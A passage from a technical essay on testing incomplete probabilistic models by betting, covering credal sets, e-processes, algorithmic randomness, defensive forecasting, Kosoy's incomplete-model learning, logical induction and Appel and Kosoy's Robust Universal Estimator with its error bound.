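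In both examples, the law that escapes refutation is a limit of members. The law that gives only 0s agrees with Pₙ for the first n rounds. Credal sets are closed, so one that contains every Pₙ also contains this law. The endless string of 0s is then no longer null under every member, and the model is true of it.

The fixed-bias model escapes one-round bets. By the law of large numbers, the share of 1s converges with probability 1 under every bias. We can raise an alarm if the share moves by more than a chosen amount after round k. The false-alarm rate tends to 0 as k grows, at a speed that doesn't depend on the bias. The inverse capital measure of divergence is therefore 0, and some e-process tends to infinity on every sequence whose share of 1s never settles. One such sequence has one 1, then two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, and no one-round Skeptic can gain anything on it.

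*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) proves composite versions of Ville's theorem in which the right measure is the highest probability under any member. These theorems apply to models against which betting strategies give test supermartingales. A matching game-theoretic account of e-processes is still an open problem.

### Which form of betting matches membership?

An e-process for a set of laws is also an e-process for the set's convex hull. Its expected value under a mixture is a weighted average of its expected values under the members, so if those are all at most 1, the average is too. Testing for a fixed bias is therefore the same as testing for an exchangeable law. If each round has finitely many possible outcomes, adding limits of laws to the set makes no difference either, because the e-process at any fixed time depends on finitely many outcomes, and their probabilities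 converge.

Worst-case expected reward has the same limitation if distant rounds have little effect on the reward. The table compares the three ways of using a model, with a fixed bias of 0.3 or 0.7 as the example.

| Use of the model | Can't tell the set from its | Laws this adds in the example |
|---|---|---|
| One-round bets | closed fork-convex hull | every law that keeps the next-bit probability in [0.3, 0.7] |
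| E-processes | convex hull, and with finitely many outcomes its closure | a random choice between the two coins, made once at the start |
| Worst-case decisions | closed convex hull | the same random choice |

The difference between the hulls can cost an agent money. Suppose an agent can pay 0.5 for a ticket on each pair of bits that is worth 1 if the bits are equal. With a fixed bias of 0.3 or 0.7, the bits are equal with probability 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58, so the agent buys the ticket. But the first bit of each pair is actually fair, and the second differs from it with probability 0.7, so the agent loses 0.2 per pair on average. The next-bit probability is always 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, so this law is in the closed fork-convex hull, and a one-round Skeptic will almost certainly never refute the model. If a Skeptic knows the true law and plays a separate game against each bias, the log of its capital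 in whichever game has left it with less grows by about 0.26 per pair in the long run.

If the model is a closed convex set of laws, an e-process can also gain at least a little in expectation whenever the true law is outside it. Some positive payoff on the first few rounds then has a higher expected value under the truth than under any member. Dividing that payoff by its highest expected value under a member gives a bet that is fair or worse under the model and favourable under the truth. Zhang, Ramdas and Wang (2023), in *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses*, prove a sharper version for the convex hull of finitely many laws, where a bet that raises expected log capital under the truth exists if and only if the truth is outside the hull. Such a bet doesn't guarantee a refutation, because a whole history happens only once and the bet may gain very little.

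The bets needed to test infra-Bayesian membership therefore depend on how the credal set links rounds. Appel and Kosoy's models let nature choose again in every round, so one-round bets are enough to test them. For a crisp causal law under which the button works with the same unknown probability in every round, Skeptic needs an e-process for the agent's policy.

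## What if the world is one fixed sequence and not a random draw?

In a deterministic world, only one sequence of observations ω is possible. The true environment is then the point mass on ω, which gives ω probability 1. By the membership criterion, the fair-coin model and the interval model [0.4, 0.6] are both false whatever ω is, because the true probability of each bit is 0 or 1. If ω contains both bits, the only true constant interval is [0, 1], which carries no information.

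This verdict can seem too harsh. Suppose the state of a world is a number between 0 and 1. Each step doubles the number and drops the whole part, and an observer sees 1 if the number was at least 1/2 before the step and 0 otherwise. The observations are the binary digits of the initial state, so the initial state determines all of them. Yet for almost every initial state, no computer program can make its capital unbounded by betting against the fair-coin model. If the initial state is picked uniformly at random, its digits are distributed like fair coin tosses, and each program has probability 0 of making its capital unbounded. There are only countably many programs, so the initial states on which any of them succeeds have total length 0. The membership criterion nevertheless rejects the fair-coin model, just as it rejects the model in which every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, which a simple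 program would typically refute in about ten rounds.

The phrase "almost every" relies on a probability law over initial states. Topology has a different standard, by which a set is negligible if it is meagre (a countable union of nowhere dense sets). De Cooman and De Bock prove that the sequences on which some constant interval other than [0, 1] is not refuted by betting form a meagre set. On a topologically typical sequence, the running share of 1s comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often. So determinism alone gives no reason to expect a world that looks like coin tosses.

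The difficulty for membership also requires a sequence that no program can compute. De Cooman and De Bock show that if a program can compute ω and both bits occur infinitely often, as in the binary digits of π, then [0, 1] is the only constant interval that survives every computable Skeptic, meaning one whose bets a program can calculate. The two criteria then reject the same constant intervals. But this result allows the programs unlimited time. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, discusses pseudorandom sequences, which an algorithm generates but which can pass tests of limited computational strength. Proofs that useful ones exist rely on plausible but unproven assumptions. If they do exist, a Skeptic with limited computing time may fail to refute the fair-coin model even in a computable world.

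### A bettor who knows the sequence

The betting criterion has a similar problem. A Skeptic who knows ω can double their capital in every round against the fair-coin model, even if a fair coin generated ω.

For a round-by-round model, let uₙ be the highest probability that the model allows for the bit that actually occurs in round n. A Skeptic who knows ω can multiply the capital by 1/uₙ in that round, so the model survives only if the infinite product u₁u₂u₃… is positive. This is again the condition on squared Hellinger distances, because the squared distance from the point mass to the model in round n is 1 − √uₙ, and if no uₙ is 0, these squared distances have a finite sum exactly when the product is positive. This Skeptic therefore agrees with the membership criterion about a deterministic world, except when the model's errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. We avoid refuting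 the fair-coin model only by excluding this Skeptic.

Gács gives an example from the computer scientist Leonid Levin that shows why we shouldn't exclude too many bets. In thirty consecutive elections, the ruling party wins between 99 and 100 per cent of the vote, and in every even-numbered election the first decimal digit of the percentage is the corresponding digit of π. If the elections were fair, that digit should be about equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. A bet on the π pattern would have returned 10¹⁵ times the stake, but nobody would have thought of placing it beforehand.

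Gács answers that few patterns have short descriptions, so we can bet on all of them in advance. Suppose we give each pattern a share of the starting capital, and halve the share for every extra bit in the pattern's description. If the π pattern takes 40 bits to describe, its share is 2⁻⁴⁰, and the bet still returns about 900 times the total capital, even though nobody had to think of π beforehand. The complete bet over all descriptions is incomputable, but a program can approximate its payoff from below.

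Admitting all programs as bettors seems a natural choice for a general theory, but other choices lead to other standards. In *Forecast Evaluation and the Relationship of Regret and Calibration*, Derr and Williamson (2024) study imaginary gamblers who may know something about the outcomes, and recover familiar scores for forecasts by limiting what the gamblers know and which bets they can make. A gambler who knows only the average outcome, and can make only certain bets, wins an amount that measures how much worse the forecasts did than the best constant forecast. Gamblers who know the average outcome for each announced forecast, and whose bets have a limited size, give a calibration score. This score measures, for example, how far the frequency of rain was from 70% on the days when the forecaster announced 70%.

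### Models that only forbid outcomes

The choice of bettors makes no difference if a model only forbids outcomes. Such a model specifies which outcomes are possible after each history and allows every distribution over them. The repeated-bit model has this form.

If ω contains no forbidden outcome, the point mass on ω satisfies the model, and even a Skeptic who knows ω can't gain anything, just as nobody can profit from the free bits in the repeated-bit model. If ω contains a forbidden outcome, the model is false, and a Skeptic who always holds the free infinite payoff on forbidden outcomes becomes infinitely rich when it occurs. The same strategy works for every violation, so Skeptic doesn't need to know anything about ω. The two criteria therefore agree on every sequence. When the observations are random, a model of this kind is true exactly when its probability of being refuted is 0.

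The agreement holds only if capital can be infinite, as *Prequential probability* (Vovk, 2009) allows. *Randomness and imprecision* (De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock, 2023) uses finite capital and gives an example where the forecast rules out the first bit that occurs, yet the sequence still counts as random for the forecasts. Skeptic can multiply the capital on that bit by any finite factor chosen in advance, but may have no further chance to profit. So with finite capital, one failed copy wouldn't refute the repeated-bit model under the infinite form of the betting criterion, but it would under the finite form, because Skeptic can choose a payoff above the threshold.

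We can also turn some claims about frequencies into prohibitions. A model can require every block of 1,000 bits to contain between 300 and 700 ones. Any sequence either satisfies this rule or breaks it, whether or not chance exists. A fair coin would break the rule in a given block with probability below 10⁻³⁴, so a world that resembles a fair coin would satisfy it for a very long time, though not for ever. But the model no longer restricts single rounds until a block is close to one of the limits. Before then, either bit can come next, and Skeptic can't make a favourable bet on it.

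### Does a surviving sequence fit some member?

A sequence that survives every admitted bet against a set of distributions might fit one particular member of the set, or it might survive only because no admitted bet works against all the members at once. Bienvenu, Gács and colleagues (2018) prove in *Algorithmic tests and randomness with respect to a class of measures* that such a sequence always fits a member if the set satisfies a condition called effective compactness.

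A test of a law P assigns each whole sequence ω a value t(ω) ≥ 0, which can be infinite, and its expected value under P is at most 1. A program that can read ω and consult the probabilities in P to any accuracy must be able to produce lower bounds that approach t(ω). A sequence is random for P if every test of P gives it a finite value. A universal test T(ω, P) is at least as large as any other test up to a constant factor, so we need to check only whether T(ω, P) is finite.

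A class test for a set C has expected value at most 1 under every member of C. If C is effectively compact, there is a universal class test, and up to a constant factor it equals

T_C(ω) = min { T(ω, P) : P in C }.

If ω passes this test, the minimum is finite, and ω is random for the member that attains it. The formula resembles playing a separate game against each member of a whole-history model, where only the lowest capital counts.

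For every P in C, the minimum is at most T(ω, P), so its expected value under P is at most 1. A program can approximate the minimum from below because compactness lets it verify a bound over infinitely many laws by checking finitely many regions that cover C. The minimum is therefore a class test. Conversely, any class test is a test of each P in C, so up to a constant factor it is at most T(ω, P) for every such P, and therefore at most the minimum.

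For laws over binary sequences, C is effectively compact if some program, given better and better approximations to a law's probabilities, eventually reports that the law is outside C when it is, and never reports this about a member. The fixed-bias model is effectively compact. A sequence passes its class test exactly when the sequence is random for some bias, even if no program can compute that bias. The sequence 010101… isn't random for any bias, so it fails the class test, but a one-round Skeptic could never gain by betting on it.

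Without compactness, a sequence can pass every class test and still not be random for any member of the model. One example is the endless string of 0s, when the model is that exactly one 1 appears, after an unknown number of 0s. Like an e-process, a class test can't rise above 1 on this string, because any finite run of 0s has probability 1 under some member.

De Cooman, Persiau and De Bock connect this theorem to ordinary betting. If a program can compute the interval that a round-by-round model gives after each history, the set of laws that satisfy the model is effectively compact. If the model also never rules out an outcome, one-round bets are as powerful as class tests, provided we admit every Skeptic whose capital a program can approximate from below. Together with the theorem of Bienvenu and colleagues, this means that a sequence survives these Skeptics against the interval model [0.4,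 0.6] exactly when it is random for some law whose next-bit probabilities all lie in that interval.

This result nearly reconciles the two criteria. If a model survives, the sequence is random for some law in the model, although the model may not contain the true environment. A sequence can be random for more than one law. Every sequence is random for its own point mass, because a test of that law can't give the sequence a value above 1. For almost every initial state, the digits in the doubling world are random both for a fair coin and for their point mass, so we can't determine which of the two is the true environment even from an infinite record.

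### Sequences that fit an interval but no computable forecast

Suppose a coin's probability of heads alternates between 0.4 and 0.6. De Cooman and De Bock show that a sequence that is random for these alternating probabilities is also random for a constant interval forecast exactly when the interval contains [0.4, 0.6]. No constant precise forecast fits the sequence, but the alternating precise forecast does, and it is easy to compute. The interval is a simpler description of a sequence that a precise forecast describes better.

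Their main theorem shows that a program can't always give a better description of this kind. For every interval [a, b] with a < b, some sequence is random for the constant interval forecast [a, b] but not for any computable precise forecast, even one that changes with time or depends on the earlier bits. The sequence also isn't random for any computable interval forecast whose greatest width is less than b − a. The theorem doesn't rule out precise forecasts that no program can compute.

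The proof builds such a precise forecast inside [a, b]. It lists all the computable precise forecasts and assigns every second round to the first, half of the remaining rounds to the next, and so on, so that each has infinitely many rounds. In each round, it sets the true probability of a 1 close to a if the assigned forecast is close to b, and close to b otherwise. A sequence drawn from this law is random for [a, b] with probability 1, because all the probabilities lie inside the interval. But each computable forecast is wrong by more than some fixed amount in infinitely many rounds, so the pair of bets that Vovk used for two forecasters gives a computable Skeptic unbounded capital against it. The law itself can't be computable, because it would then be on the list and would have to differ from itself.

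This fits the class-test theorem, which guarantees only that some member of the model suits the sequence. An interval can therefore be the most precise unrefuted forecast available to a forecaster that has to run on a computer, even though a precise law produced every bit.

If a sequence is computably random for two constant intervals, it is also computably random for their overlap. This can fail for changing forecasts, since a sequence can be computably random for each of several forecasts that no coin could satisfy together. For constant intervals, suppose the overlap takes its lower end from an interval I and its upper end from an interval J. The price of a bet on 0 depends only on the lower end, so any such bet is also allowed against I. Likewise, any bet on 1 is also allowed against J. A Skeptic's capital against the overlap is therefore the product of two capitals, one from bets against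 I and one from bets against J. Both stay bounded because the sequence is computably random for I and J, so their product is bounded too.

### What the true environment could be

The membership criterion is easiest to understand if the true environment is a physical chance law. In textbook quantum mechanics, a radioactive atom has a definite probability of decaying in the next hour, and nothing in the theory determines the moment of decay. A law like this explains why frequencies are stable, which determinism alone doesn't. It also applies to experiments that nobody performs, so a claim about what would happen if an agent pressed a button can be true even if the agent never presses it, though a deterministic law that covers all possible actions would have this advantage too. But it's much less clear that a chance law governs a stock market or the people in a house.

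One can also treat the true environment as a device in a proof. Ville's inequality bounds the chance of a false refutation under every law in a model, and it doesn't require that any of these laws exist in nature. Worst-case rewards don't require this either, since they are lower bounds for every law in the credal set. If the set contains the point mass on the actual sequence, the worst-case reward is a lower bound on the reward the agent receives, because an expectation under a point mass is the value on that one sequence. On this reading, a theorem about laws can be useful even in a world without chance. But if the set contains only laws such as the fair coin, we still need a reason to expect that the actual sequence isn't among the improbable exceptions.

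The remaining option is to do without a true environment and judge a model only by the record. Philip Dawid's prequential principle, as Vovk states it, is that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts and the outcomes, not the strategy that produced the forecasts. If a meteorologist announces a 70% chance of rain and it stays dry, we can score the forecast without asking what they would have announced after a different week of weather. That question may have no answer, since the forecasts may depend on temperatures and winds that aren't part of the record.

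Vovk proves that, for binary outcomes, this approach gives the same verdicts as one that assumes an underlying law. Let E be an event that concerns the forecasts and the outcomes, for example that the average difference between them doesn't tend to 0. There are two ways to measure how improbable E is:

- The game-theoretic measure is the upper probability of E, the starting capital that Skeptic needs to be sure of reaching 1 if E happens, with all bets at the announced forecasts.
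- The measure-theoretic one considers every complete law the forecaster might be using, computes the probability of E when that law supplies both the forecasts and the outcomes, and takes the highest value (or the least upper bound).

Vovk's theorem is that the two numbers are equal for every analytic set, a class that includes all events of practical interest. Ville's inequality shows that the game-theoretic number is at least as large as the other, and the reverse inequality is harder to prove. So E has probability 0 under every law that could have produced the forecasts if and only if some betting strategy makes the bettor infinitely rich whenever E happens.

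The theorem makes it easier to test forecasts without assuming a true environment, because that assumption doesn't change how strongly an event counts against them. But the theorem applies to events that we name in advance, so we still need another way to choose which events to test and which bettors to admit. The prequential principle is also less useful for an agent that acts, because no test of the forecasts and outcomes can reveal a model's errors about actions the agent never takes, even though a physical law, deterministic or not, would still make the model false.

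## How can a learner use bets to find the models that are true?

In Skeptic's game, the model sets the odds and Skeptic tries to get rich by betting at them. A learner with a list of incomplete models can reverse these roles. The learner announces a forecast, a single distribution that sets a price for every bet, and each model on the list has a bettor who bets against the forecast. Suppose the forecast gives the next bit a 0.5 probability of being 1, while one of the models gives it at least 0.7. A ticket that pays 1 if the bit is 1 then costs 0.5. If the model is true, the ticket is worth at least 0.7 on average, so the model's bettor buys it.

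If the learner could always find forecasts at which no bettor grows rich, the bettor for a true model would have to run out of favourable bets, which happens only when the forecasts come to agree with the model.

### Forecasts that leave nothing to win

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) showed how to find such forecasts for one bettor and one bit at a time. Before each forecast, Skeptic announces how many tickets on 1 to buy at each possible price p. This order is a continuous function S(p), and a negative value means Skeptic sells tickets. The forecaster then announces p, Reality chooses the bit y, and Skeptic's capital changes by S(p)(y − p).

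The forecaster can prevent Skeptic's capital from ever rising, whatever Reality does. If S(p) = 0 at some price, the forecaster announces that price and no bet takes place. If S is positive at every price, the forecaster announces 1, so Skeptic pays 1 each for tickets worth at most 1. If S is negative at every price, the forecaster announces 0, so Skeptic gives tickets away. One of these cases always applies because S is continuous. For example, if Skeptic orders 0.6 − p tickets, the forecaster always announces 0.6.

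The defence works only if Skeptic's bets change continuously with the forecast. In Philip Dawid's counterexample, Reality chooses 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A Skeptic who buys one ticket when the price is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above gains at least 0.5 in every round. If Skeptic has to move gradually from buying to selling as the price changes, there is a price at which he does neither, and the forecaster can announce it. Vovk and colleagues note that the forecasts then tend to 0.5 against Dawid's Reality. They are still always on the wrong side of 0.5, but people who read them with limited precision can't notice this.

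*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* and *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) extend the theorem beyond binary outcomes. *Predictions as statements and decisions* presents the theorem as the game-theoretic counterpart of a lemma by Leonid Levin about tests of randomness.

### A price for every future

In the 2017 paper on incomplete models, Kosoy uses the same idea for forecasts of the whole infinite sequence of observations. A bet is now a continuous function β(μ, x), which gives a payout for each forecast μ and each sequence x. The gambler pays the payout's expected value under the forecast, so the profit is

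β(μ, x) − E_μ[β(μ, x′)],

where x′ is a sequence drawn from μ. Under the forecast itself, the expected profit is zero.

For any such bet, some forecast makes it unwinnable. Each forecast μ has a set of sequences on which the bet pays most, and a set of all the distributions that give those sequences probability 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem implies that some μ belongs to its own set of distributions. Under this forecast, the bet's expected payout equals its highest possible payout. The gambler pays that amount, so they can at best break even. With a single bit, this gives the three cases of the simple defence.

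A forecast of this kind gives odds on bets that link distant rounds, such as a bet that bits 10 and 1,000 will be equal. The fixed-bias model gives Skeptic no useful one-round odds, but a gambler betting on the model's behalf avoids this problem because the odds come from the forecast.

### Dominating a countable list of gamblers

The fixed point deals with one gambler, but a learner needs to handle a whole list. Kosoy combines the gamblers into one by adding up their bets with suitable weights. However, one gambler's unlimited losses could offset another's unlimited gains, so that the total stays at zero. To prevent this, each gambler has copies with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy makes the same bets as the original, but scales them down when they might lose more than its remaining budget.

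The copy with budget b has weight 1/b³, and the kth gambler on the list has weight 1/k². The most that all the copies together can lose is therefore

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)² ≈ 2.7.

In every round, the learner announces a forecast at which the combined bet cannot win, so the weighted total never rises above zero. Suppose some gambler's losses stay below a fixed amount b₀. That gambler's copies with budgets above b₀ then bet as the original does. If the original's gains were unbounded, theirs would be too, and they would eventually exceed 2.7, the most that all the other copies can lose together. The total would then be positive, which is impossible.

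In Kosoy's terms, a forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence where the gambler's losses stay bounded, the gambler's gains stay bounded too. Bets that are still open count at their lowest possible value when measuring losses and at their highest when measuring gains. For every countable list of gamblers, some forecaster dominates them all.

With these weights, if the gambler at the top of the list never loses as much as 1, it can't gain more than about 0.9. The limit grows roughly with the square of a gambler's position on the list, so it is much looser further down.

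Dominance holds on every sequence of observations, even if Reality chooses them after seeing the forecasts, and its proof doesn't assume a true environment. But for the same reason, dominance doesn't show that the forecasts are good. If every model on the list is false, every gambler may lose without limit, and dominance then has no consequences.

### Where the proof needs a true model

Kosoy's convergence theorem covers any countable list of incomplete models. Suppose the true law belongs to a model on the list, and each distribution in that model is conditioned on the observations so far. Then with probability 1, the distance between the forecast and the set of conditioned distributions tends to 0. Conditioning every distribution in a model can make a worst-case agent abandon its plan, but this theorem uses the conditioned set only as a target for the forecast.

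The distance is the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, which compares the expected values that two distributions give to bounded, smoothly varying functions, so events far in the future count for little. In the repeated-bit example, Kosoy halves the weight of a disagreement with each further round ahead. The forecasts therefore become reliable over any fixed number of rounds ahead, but not over the whole infinite future at once, which is the stronger conclusion of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem.

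The proof has to supply each model M with a gambler who profits whenever M is true and the forecast is wrong about it. Suppose the forecast μ is at distance r from M, and r is more than some tolerance ε. Because M is convex, the Hahn–Banach separation theorem gives a function f with a higher expected value under every member of M than under μ:

E_ν[f] − E_μ[f] ≥ ½ r(r − ε) for every ν in M.

The gambler buys f at the forecast's price. If the true law is in M, it is one of the distributions ν in this inequality, so the bet is profitable on average, even though the gambler doesn't know which member is true. The proof uses membership here because if the true law were outside M, f could have a lower expected value under the truth than under the forecast.

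The size of f is at most r − ε, so the bet shrinks to zero as the forecast comes within ε of the model. This keeps the gambler's bets continuous, as the fixed-point theorem requires. It also means the expected profit is at least ε/2 times the size of f, so the gambler never takes a large risk for a tiny expected gain.

This matters because a gambler with favourable bets could still be unlucky. If we group the bets so that the stakes in each group add up to about 1, each group has an expected profit of at least some fixed α > 0. After l groups, the expected total profit is at least αl. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the chance that the actual profit falls short of this by more than l^(3/4) shrinks so fast that such shortfalls happen only finitely often. With probability 1, therefore, the gambler either stakes a finite amount in total or makes an infinite profit, and the losses stay bounded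 in both cases.

The gambler must also avoid having too many bets open at once, because bets on the distant future can take a long time to settle. Kosoy's gamblers place a new bet only when the possible values of their existing bets differ by at most 1.

If M is true, then with probability 1 its gambler's losses stay bounded, and by dominance so do the gains. The total stake must then be finite, so the bets shrink to zero and the forecast ends up within ε of M. If each model has a gambler for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the forecast converges to M.

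In the repeated-bit example, the forecaster comes to give each future copy a probability close to 1. This happens on every sequence that respects the pattern, without exception, because the model contains the point mass on each such sequence. Kosoy also considers a model in which each observation takes one of three values, each with probability at least 0.1. This model is true of anything seen through a faulty sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time, however complicated the process behind the sensor is.

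The forecast converges to every true model on the list, but it may not converge to the true probabilities. Suppose a coin has bias 0.85 and the only model on the list is "the bits are independent, with one fixed unknown bias". A forecaster who always treats the bits as fair coin tosses is consistent with this model, because a fair coin is still fair whatever the past tosses were. To learn the bias, the learner must also list narrower models, such as "the fixed bias is between 0.8 and 0.9". If the list includes every interval with rational endpoints, the forecast for the next bit must end up close to each interval that contains 0.85, so it converges to 0.85.

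### The same idea applied to logic

Kosoy adapted this method from logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true, and a theorem prover gradually settles which sentences are true.

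A trader exploits this market if the possible values of their holdings over time have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor always exists. As with Kosoy's gamblers, the traders' bets must vary continuously with the prices.

This one condition implies many good properties. For example, every price must converge, because if the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could forever buy at the lower level and sell at the higher one. The proof in *Logical Induction* (2016) also has to limit how much the trader buys, because a trader who could lose an unlimited amount doesn't count as exploiting the market.

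Logical induction has no true probability law. Whether a sentence follows from the axioms is a fixed fact, and a trader who finds a real pattern among these facts can profit from it. Kosoy's observations can be random, so a pattern in them has to be a property of the law that produces them. The 2017 paper also doesn't limit the gamblers' computing time, and its forecaster isn't an algorithm that anyone could run.

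### The Robust Universal Estimator

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper contains a version, the Robust Universal Estimator, that a computer can run if there are finitely many models and possible observations. For each action a, it outputs a market price m, which is a distribution over the next observation. Each model in the list H has its own bettor. A uniform bettor with a negligible share of the wealth prevents division by zero, and a pessimistic bettor profits when the expected reward under the prices is too high.

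Let q be the distribution in the model's credal set that is closest to m, and let D² be the squared Hellinger distance between them. When the observation o occurs, the estimator multiplies the wealth of the model's bettor by

√(q(o)/m(o)) + D².

This bet is fair at the market price because the expected value of the square root under m is Σ √(m(o)q(o)) = 1 − D², and adding D² gives 1. If m is in the credal set, q equals m and the factor is always 1, so the bettor doesn't bet.

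Take the model in which the probability of a 1 is at least 0.7, and let the market price be 0.5. The closest member has probability 0.7, and D² = 1 − √0.35 − √0.15 ≈ 0.021. The bettor's factors are

√1.4 + 0.021 ≈ 1.204 after a 1 and √0.6 + 0.021 ≈ 0.796 after a 0.

Their mean is 1 if the two bits are equally likely. If the true probability is 0.7, the mean is

0.7 × 1.204 + 0.3 × 0.796 ≈ 1.082,

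and it is higher still for any larger probability. The bet is therefore favourable under every member of the model.

Bayesian updating would multiply the weight of a complete hypothesis with probability 0.7 by 1.4 or 0.6, depending on the outcome. Bayes' rule needs a single probability for the observation, which an incomplete model doesn't have. The estimator uses the closest member of the model's set instead, and its bets are more cautious.

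### How the market sets its price

The price has to keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. Appel and Kosoy achieve this by choosing the m that minimises the average of 2D² over the bettors, weighted by their wealth, with an extra term for the pessimistic bettor. If we ignore that bettor for simplicity, the derivative of the weighted average of 2D² with respect to m(o) is minus the weighted average of √(q(o)/m(o)). At the minimum, this derivative must be the same for every observation o, or moving some probability from one observation to another would lower the average. So the total wealth after the round is the same for every o. Since each bet is fair at m, that total must equal the wealth before the round.

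Suppose there are only two bettors, one for the model "the probability of a 1 is at least 0.7" and one for the model "the probability of a 1 is at most 0.3", and each starts with half of the wealth. The price is 0.5 by symmetry. After a 1, the first bettor has about 60.2% of the wealth and the second has about 39.8%. The next price is about 0.54, since the richer bettor has more influence on it.

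If the coin's actual bias is 0.9, the price climbs towards 0.7 and stops there, because at 0.7 the bettor for the true model has no reason to bet and no other bettor pushes the price higher. As in the 2017 theorem, the forecast approaches the true model but may not approach the actual probabilities.

### A bound on the total error

The estimator gives almost half of the initial wealth to the pessimistic bettor and divides the other half equally among the models, so each model's bettor starts with 1/(2|H|), where |H| is the number of models. Appel and Kosoy prove that for every true model on the list, with probability at least 1 − δ,

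Σ D² ≤ ln(2|H|/δ),

where the sum runs over all the rounds and D² measures the distance from the market price to the true model. If the agent chooses its actions at random, each round's term is an average over the actions, weighted by the probability of taking them. Prices for actions that the agent never takes can therefore remain wrong.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With a thousand models and δ = 1%, it is about 12.2. If "the probability of a 1 is at least 0.7" is true, each round with a price of 0.5 or less adds at least 0.021 to the sum, so there can be at most 578 such rounds. Appel and Kosoy note that the bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating with complete hypotheses.

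The proof compares an upper and a lower limit on the wealth of a true model's bettor. Let W be the factor by which this wealth has grown. The bettor started with 1/(2|H|) of the total wealth and can't own more than all of it, so W ≤ 2|H|.

For the lower limit, let p be the true distribution of the next observation. Dropping the D² from the bettor's factor makes its reciprocal larger, so the expected reciprocal is at most Σ p(o) √(m(o)/q(o)). Since p is in the credal set and q is the member closest to m, the projection inequality that justified Skeptic's bets against a credal set applies here too. It gives

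Σ p(o) √(m(o)/q(o)) ≤ Σ q(o) √(m(o)/q(o)) = 1 − D² ≤ exp(−D²).

It follows that exp(Σ D²)/W has an expected value of at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise,

exp(Σ D²) ≤ W/δ ≤ 2|H|/δ,

and taking logarithms gives the bound.

The argument again uses the assumption that p is in the credal set only once, in the projection inequality, which can fail for a p outside the set. In the worked round with a price of 0.5, the expected reciprocal of the bettor's factor is about 0.958 if the true probability of a 1 is 0.7. If the coin is fair, the model is false and the expected reciprocal is about 1.044, which is above 1, so the argument fails.

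The bound also extends to infinite lists. Appel and Kosoy choose finitely many models such that every model on the list is within Hellinger distance ε of one of them, and then enlarge each chosen model to include every distribution within ε of it. If a model on the list is true, the enlarged version of a nearby model is also true. If N is the number of models chosen, the total error over T rounds is then at most

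2 ln(2N/δ) + 8Tε².

Among all the models of the form "the probability of a 1 is at least c", for c between 0 and 1, 556 are enough when ε = 0.001. For a million rounds and δ = 1%, the bound is about 31, or 0.00003 per round. This trick doesn't work for complete hypotheses, because enlarging a single distribution turns it into an incomplete model.

### Ruin as refutation

The proof of the error bound also shows that when a model's bettor loses money, a Skeptic who bets against the model gains. For every environment consistent with the model, the expected reciprocal of the bettor's factor is at most 1 in each round. So 1/W is a test supermartingale, and we can read it as Skeptic's capital. In the worked round, Skeptic's bet pays about 0.83 if the outcome is 1 and 1.26 if it is 0. Its expected value is at most 0.958 when the probability of a 1 is at least 0.7, so Skeptic's rules allow it.

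Ville's inequality implies that a true model's bettor has at most a 1% chance of ever losing 99% of the starting wealth. A loss that large therefore refutes the model under the finite form of the betting criterion, with a threshold of 100. If the coin is fair and the price stays at 0.5, the bettor for "at least 0.7" typically loses that much after about 216 rounds. For the infinite form, Kosoy's 2017 theorem similarly shows that a true model's gambler almost surely avoids unbounded losses, so unbounded losses refute the model.

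A bettor's survival is weaker evidence, because it depends on who else is in the market. Suppose the interval model [0.4, 0.6] is the only one on the list and the coin has bias 0.7. If the price stays inside the interval, the model's bettor never bets and so never loses money. A Skeptic who suspected a bias of 0.7 would soon refute the model, but nobody in this market bets on that suspicion.

### Why the forecaster's own survival shows little

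The forecaster in these constructions also survives every bet on the list, but this is no evidence that the forecasts are accurate. The forecaster sees each bettor's order before announcing a price, and can therefore survive in any world. In the game that tests a model, the model's odds come first and Skeptic responds to them.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes defensive forecasting as a way to correct past mistakes that works whether or not the future resembles the past. In one example, a forecaster predicts a sequence of bits and is scored by the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. The forecaster starts with 0, then predicts 1 if the sum of the past bits exceeds the sum of the past forecasts, and 0 otherwise, which amounts to repeating the previous bit. After T rounds, the two averages differ by at most 1/T on any sequence.

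On the sequence 010101…, this forecaster is wrong in every round after the first. After 100 rounds the average forecast is 0.49 and the average outcome is 0.5, so by this standard the record is almost perfect. Vovk and colleagues similarly point out that a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that the announced probabilities match the observed frequencies, while ignoring useful information. For example, someone who always announces 0.5 on the alternating sequence is calibrated.

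To improve its forecasts, a learner has to face stronger betting strategies. When Vovk and colleagues built a forecaster to withstand a range of calibration bets, its forecasts on 1,000 random bits were almost the same as if it had estimated the coin's bias from the share of 1s so far. When they added 1,000 zeros, it adjusted fairly quickly. To make a forecaster predict the alternating sequence, we need a bettor who bets on alternation and keeps winning until the forecasts change.

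In the Robust Universal Estimator, the bettors' total wealth stays constant even if every model is false. The learner gets information about the world from how that wealth moves between them.

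## Where do regret bounds use the assumption that a model is true?

The Robust Universal Estimator only makes forecasts, but an agent also has to choose actions, and it learns nothing about the actions it never tries. Appel and Kosoy pair the estimator with a rule for choosing actions and prove a bound on the agent's regret. Their proof uses the assumption that the model is true only to prove a limit on how far the forecasts can deviate from the model in total, and it uses this limit twice.

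### Regret against the worst-case value

The worst-case value of a model M is the highest expected reward that an agent can secure against every environment the model allows:

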